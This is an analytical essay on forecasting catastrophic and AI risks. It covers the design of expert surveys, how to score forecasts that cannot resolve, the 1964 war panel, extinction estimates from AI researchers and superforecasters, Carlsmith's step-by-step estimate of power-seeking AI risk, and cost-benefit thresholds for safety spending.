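Organisers of an AI timeline survey should publish every respondent's answers without names, along with broad facts such as field and type of employer. Other researchers could then combine the answers differently, or check whether company staff and academics disagree. For small groups, the organisers would have to leave out details that could identify someone.

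For each year they ask about, survey organizers should report the median and mean probability, the shares of respondents who answered below 10% and above 90%, and the share who think the event will probably never happen. They should announce their main pooling rule before they see the answers. Otherwise they could choose a pooled estimate of 5.5% or 21.4% to suit the conclusion they prefer.

Survey organizers should print a baseline beside the experts' figures. For computing power, spending or the length of task that AI can complete, the baseline can extend the recent trend. High-level machine intelligence has no such trend, but organizers could instead poll educated non-experts, as Muehlhauser suggested for Open Philanthropy. The institute's panel already includes about 1,400 members of the public. Their median forecast for the best AI score in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics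 problems, was 50%, compared with the experts' 75%, so the outcome will show whether expertise helped on this question.

The survey should also keep the same panel for years and score its forecasts. Gordon and Helmer thought that a contract might stop members from dropping out. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first two waves but by only 4% between the next two. The institute plans to run the panel for at least three years and to repeat earlier questions from the second year. Surveying a small new sample each year would show whether the remaining members still resemble the field.

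Sarma and colleagues point out that too few AI forecasts have resolved so far to judge anyone's calibration. A panel that answers several short-range questions every month will build a usable record within a few years. The organisers could then publish a performance-weighted figure next to the plain median, and test both on questions that resolve after they have fixed the weights. The median is the safer headline figure until the weighted one proves more accurate in that test.

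## Can forecasts of catastrophe be checked?

The war panel of the 1964 study estimated the chance of another major war within 10 years and within 25, first in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and again in January 1964. The median for 10 years was 10% both times. For 25 years, Gordon and Helmer give a median of 25% in their summary and 20% in their comments on the results. They don't explain the difference, but they mention a significant fall between the rounds, so 25% is probably the June figure and 20% the January one.

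The panel's membership had changed in between, which could explain some of the fall. But none of the people who answered both times raised their ten-year estimate, and the typical cut was a fifth, for example from 10% to 8%. Gordon and Helmer thought events in those seven months had made most of the panel more hopeful. They didn't name the events, but in that time the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline between their capitals and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones.

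In their portrait of 1984, Gordon and Helmer describe the "major war" as a "third world war", and there was none by 1974 or 1989. A looser reading of the term would change the result. The panel put 37% of the risk on a minor war growing more violent, which is roughly what happened in Vietnam from 1965. More than a million people died, but the two superpowers never fought each other directly.

### How much one peaceful period tells us

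Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a world war within 25 years at 5%, 25% and 50%, and someone initially considered all three equally likely to be right.

| Forecast | Brier score if no war | Brier score if war | Belief in this forecast after no war | Belief in this forecast after a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 43% | 6% |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 34% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 23% | 63% |

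When no war comes, the lowest forecast always gets the best Brier score, even if a higher one was more accurate. A forecast that war was impossible would get a perfect zero. If the true chance was 25%, a forecaster who said 5% would have a 75% chance of scoring better than one who said 25%. The more accurate forecaster scores better only on average (0.19 against 0.23, where lower is better), and a single case can't reveal that average.

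The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecast over another. It is the probability of the outcome according to the first forecast, divided by its probability according to the second. For 25 years without a world war, the ratio between the forecasts of 5% and 25% is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.75} \approx 1.27$$

which is very weak evidence. A war would have favoured the higher forecast by a factor of five. To build up a ratio of 20 in favour of the lower forecast would take about 13 such periods without a war, or more than 300 years. Even if we assume that the yearly risk stayed constant and count all the years from 1964 to 2026, the ratio is only 1.8. The panel's 25% may have been far too high, but the absence of a war barely counts against it.

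Near misses provide some more evidence. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. Such incidents suggest that a forecast of almost zero would have been too low. But to use them in a score, someone has to estimate how likely each was to end in war, and nobody can check that estimate either.

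Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to score one that came true. Such forecasts can be scored only if extinction has not happened, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should always give a probability of zero. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, where the stakes are extreme, feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes for the distant outcomes are hard to find.

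### Warnings that change the outcome

The 1964 panellist who warned that forecasts might bring about or prevent what they describe also thought that this made them circular. Gordon and Helmer replied with a short mathematical argument, and noted that Herbert Simon had published a more detailed version in 1954 about election predictions. Let $e$ be the probability of an event if nobody announces a forecast, and $f(x)$ its probability if someone announces that it is $x$. If the announcement has no effect, $f(x) = e$ for every $x$. If the forecast is self-fulfilling, $f$ rises with $x$, and if it is self-defeating, $f$ falls. A forecast is consistent if it is still right after the announcement, that is, if

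$$f(x) = x$$

They concluded that at least one consistent forecast always exists. This is true if $f$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never makes the probability jump. Since $f(x)$ is a probability, $f(x) - x$ can't be negative at $x = 0$ or positive at $x = 1$, so it must equal zero for some $x$ from 0 to 1. There is exactly one such point if $f$ falls as $x$ rises, but there may be several if $f$ rises with $x$, in which case a low forecast and a high one could both be self-fulfilling.

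Gordon and Helmer didn't mention continuity, but without it there may be no forecast that remains correct once announced. Suppose the real chance of war is 20%, and governments will act to cut it to 2% only if a panel announces a chance of at least 10%. Any announcement of 10% or more is then wrong because the real chance falls to 2%, and any lower announcement is wrong because the real chance stays at 20%. The panel can still give two conditional forecasts, 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act.

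With a more gradual response there is a consistent forecast, but it may not be the safest one to publish. Suppose that

$$f(x) = 0.25 - 0.5x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{0.25}{1.5} \approx 16.7\%$$

Suppose the chance of war is 25% if the panel publishes no forecast. Publishing a forecast of 25% would lower the chance to 12.5%, while publishing a forecast of 16.7% would lower it to 16.7%. Only the second forecast matches the chance of war after publication, but the first reduces that chance more, so a panellist who wants to prevent a war has a reason to exaggerate.

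Suppose that the panel publishes 25%, governments respond, and no war comes. The outcome would have been the same if there had never been much danger, so a successful warning looks like a false alarm. People still argue about whether this happened with the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and few important systems failed. But countries that had spent much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. A warning about human extinction allows no such comparison, because it concerns the whole world and there is no other world to compare it with.

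The war panel's forecasts are also hard to score because they depended on policy. Gordon and Helmer gave an 80 to 85% chance of avoiding a third world war until 1984 if present trends continued, and 95% with suitable policies. Governments carried out some of the measures the panel favoured. The superpowers made their retaliatory forces more secure by putting missiles on submarines, and in 1968 they signed a treaty to stop nuclear weapons spreading. But governments never set up the proposed United Nations police force that no country could veto. A scorer can't tell which forecast applied, or whether the measures made any difference.

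Forecasts about AI can have opposing effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed up development, but also give governments reason to think regulation is urgent. They compare this with Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry tried to keep. A published forecast that AI is likely to be dangerous could lead to more safety research, or it could lead investors to believe that the technology is powerful enough to be worth a lot of money. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so it is unclear whether $f$ rises or falls.

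### How likely do experts think an AI catastrophe is?

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about extinction in several ways. Grace and colleagues reported these results from the 2023 survey.

| What the respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
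| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19% |

The last figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, but the last figure's median is twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no respondent was inconsistent, but naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. The surveys' dates for "every task" and "every occupation" contradict each other in the same way.

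The gap between the medians and means shows that a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, which would leave people alive. In another question, respondents divided 100% among possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was again 5%. Researchers may have given the same figure because they hold a stable view, or merely because 5% is a convenient way to say "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

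In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.4%. It would help to know which estimate the more accurate forecasters were closer to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions that had resolved, and compared the groups' views on various long-term risks. Accuracy was almost unrelated to those views, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

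One side may still be more right than the other about extinction. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by just 0.18 standard deviations, so a modest link between accuracy and views on extinction could easily have gone undetected. The specialists gave an average probability of 25% to four AI results that happened, while the superforecasters gave 10%. That is a reason to take the specialists' views on the speed of AI progress more seriously, but someone who correctly expects fast progress can still be wrong that AI will kill everyone.

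The institute also found that individual participants did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change. It attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. The same rule would have correctly predicted peace in every year of the Cold War. But it would miss every catastrophe, so we can learn little about who would recognise real danger from whether forecasters beat it on short-range questions.

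### Indicators that both sides accept

After the tournament, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* proposed a more direct approach. People who disagree about a risk would agree on which shorter-range questions should change their estimates, then wait for the answers. Writing down those questions in advance makes it harder for either side to explain away the result.

One tournament question due by 2030 asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of AI widely known, will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio is 9 in the specialists' favour. If he doesn't, it is only $0.99/0.91 \approx 1.09$ in the superforecasters' favour, so the likelier outcome, like the absence of a world war, will provide almost no evidence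 about which group forecasts better.

There is also a mathematical limit on how far an indicator can move a sceptic. Let $P$ be someone's present probability of a catastrophe, $q$ the chance that person gives the indicator, and $r$ the probability of catastrophe that person would give after seeing it. The catastrophes that follow the indicator are only some of all possible catastrophes, so $qr$ can't exceed $P$, and

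$$r \le \frac{P}{q}$$

If sceptics think an indicator is fairly likely, seeing it can't bring them close to the worried group's estimate of the risk unless they contradict their earlier forecasts. The sceptical group in the institute's 2023 discussions put the risk from AI at 0.12%. A sceptic who shares that estimate and thinks an indicator is 10% likely can't consistently plan to go above 1.2% after seeing it. To plan on reaching the worried group's 20%, the sceptic would have to think the indicator at most 0.6% likely. This helps explain why the participants expected even one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

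### Breaking the forecast into steps

A forecaster can also divide a catastrophe into a chain of events and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for the risk that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI systems that plan and act towards goals | 65% |
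| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that are attractive but unsafe | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Breaking the forecast into steps lets people see which step they disagree about and check some of them. It will become clear whether people can build such systems, and a trillion dollars of damage would be hard to overlook. But much of the doubt is about whether such damage would lead to a permanent loss of human power, and nobody can test that step safely.

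A chain can also look more precise than it is. If every estimate in the table were ten percentage points higher, with the last one capped at 100%, the product would be about 13%. The product of a long chain may be too low, because people hesitate to put any step close to 100% and because a chain leaves out every other route to the same disaster. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

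### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Organisers can't wait for an extinction forecast to resolve before paying people for accuracy, but they can ask forecasters to predict each other's answers and check those predictions as soon as the survey closes. Caviola and Saad (2025) used this method in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked for the chance that one would exist by 2040. Participants then predicted the median answer of their own expert group, and their accuracy on this and a similar question helped determine their pay.

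| Group | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI specialists greatly overestimated how sceptical their colleagues were. Caviola and Saad suggest that people who expect digital minds soon may keep that to themselves for social or professional reasons, or that participants may have overlooked how many such people had agreed to take part. There were only seven professional forecasters, so their result could easily be chance. But the AI specialists' error is a useful finding about the field, because people who misjudge their colleagues' opinions may be afraid to state their own.

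Digital minds are an extreme case of a subject whose forecasts can't be scored. Scientists have no accepted test for subjective experience in a machine, so people might not agree that a digital mind exists even after someone has built one. The median participant gave a 4.5% chance that someone would have built one by the end of 2025, and nobody can check whether that happened.

Paying forecasters to predict their peers' answers can encourage careful thought. If they believe everyone else is working hard to find the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. But if they expect the others to repeat a familiar number, their best strategy is to repeat it too, and the group could then predict its own answers perfectly while being wrong about the world. The scores therefore measure how well people know their field's opinions, and organisers have to report the results that way. The Forecasting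 Research Institute at first failed to do so with its panel's predicted vote shares.

### Very small probabilities

The difference between 0.4% and 3% matters a great deal for policy, but people may not be able to make such fine distinctions. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* says that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but tend to give it far too much weight when asked to think about it. A survey on extinction asks people to think about such an event, so its questions may create some of the concern they are meant to measure.

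Survey organisers can test how well respondents handle small probabilities by asking about rare events whose frequency the organisers know, such as plane crashes or large earthquakes in a given region. They can ask for the same probability as a percentage and as odds, and see whether the answers match. They can also check whether a respondent gives extinction from all causes at least as high a probability as extinction from AI. Failing these checks is a good reason to distrust a respondent's figures, though someone who knows nothing about AI could pass them all.

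The scoring rule also affects how clearly forecasts can be told apart. If an event happens, forecasts of 0.4% and 3% get almost the same Brier scores, 0.99 and 0.94. A logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them much better, at 5.5 and 3.5. But no rule can make up for a lack of events. Telling a true rate of 0.4% from one of 3%, with a likelihood ratio of 20, would take about 113 independent questions on which nothing happened. Organisers could collect that many questions about coups, epidemics and industrial accidents, but skill at forecasting those may not carry over to extinction.

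### Using numbers that nobody can score

A decision maker often doesn't need the exact probability, only whether it is high enough to justify a particular measure. If a measure costs $C$, removes a share $s$ of the risk and would prevent a loss worth $L$, it is worth its cost when

$$p > \frac{C}{sL}$$

Suppose a government values the loss at $100 trillion and is considering a safety programme that would cut the risk by a tenth. If the programme costs $1 billion, it is worth funding when the risk is above 0.01%. The specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.4% are both above that, so the government doesn't have to decide who is right. If the programme costs $100 billion, the threshold rises to 1%, and the decision depends on which group the government believes. It would then make sense to look for a cheaper version, or to spend some money on finding out more before committing the rest.

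This calculation also relies on a guess about the programme's effect on the risk. A second problem is that someone who sets the loss high enough can use a tiny probability to justify almost any expense. Comparing several programmes reduces this second problem, because they compete for the same money. The calculation covers only costs and benefits that someone has put a price on, so two governments that accept the same forecast can reasonably choose differently.

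Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AI forecasts as military planners treat possible wars. Planners pick cases that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and work out a response to each, even if they disagree about how likely an attack is. This approach makes good sense for preparations that would help in many situations, such as secure computer systems or a plan for shutting down a dangerous model. It helps less with expensive choices, such as a long pause in AI development, where the probability of catastrophe matters.

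The reasons behind a forecast can be more useful than the number. The war panel attributed 45% of the risk to the escalation of a political crisis, 37% to the escalation of a minor war, 11% to accidents and 7% to a surprise attack in a calm period. Gordon and Helmer concluded that governments should look for better ways to prevent escalation and accidents, which was sensible whether the chance of war was 5% or 25%. Open Nuclear Network (2024) also collected reasons along with forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Participants saw conflict between hostile states and the spread of nuclear weapons as the main dangers, while those who were less worried stressed deterrence and better safety mechanisms. Governments can inspect safety mechanisms and count the countries with nuclear weapons now, without waiting until 2045 to score the forecasts.
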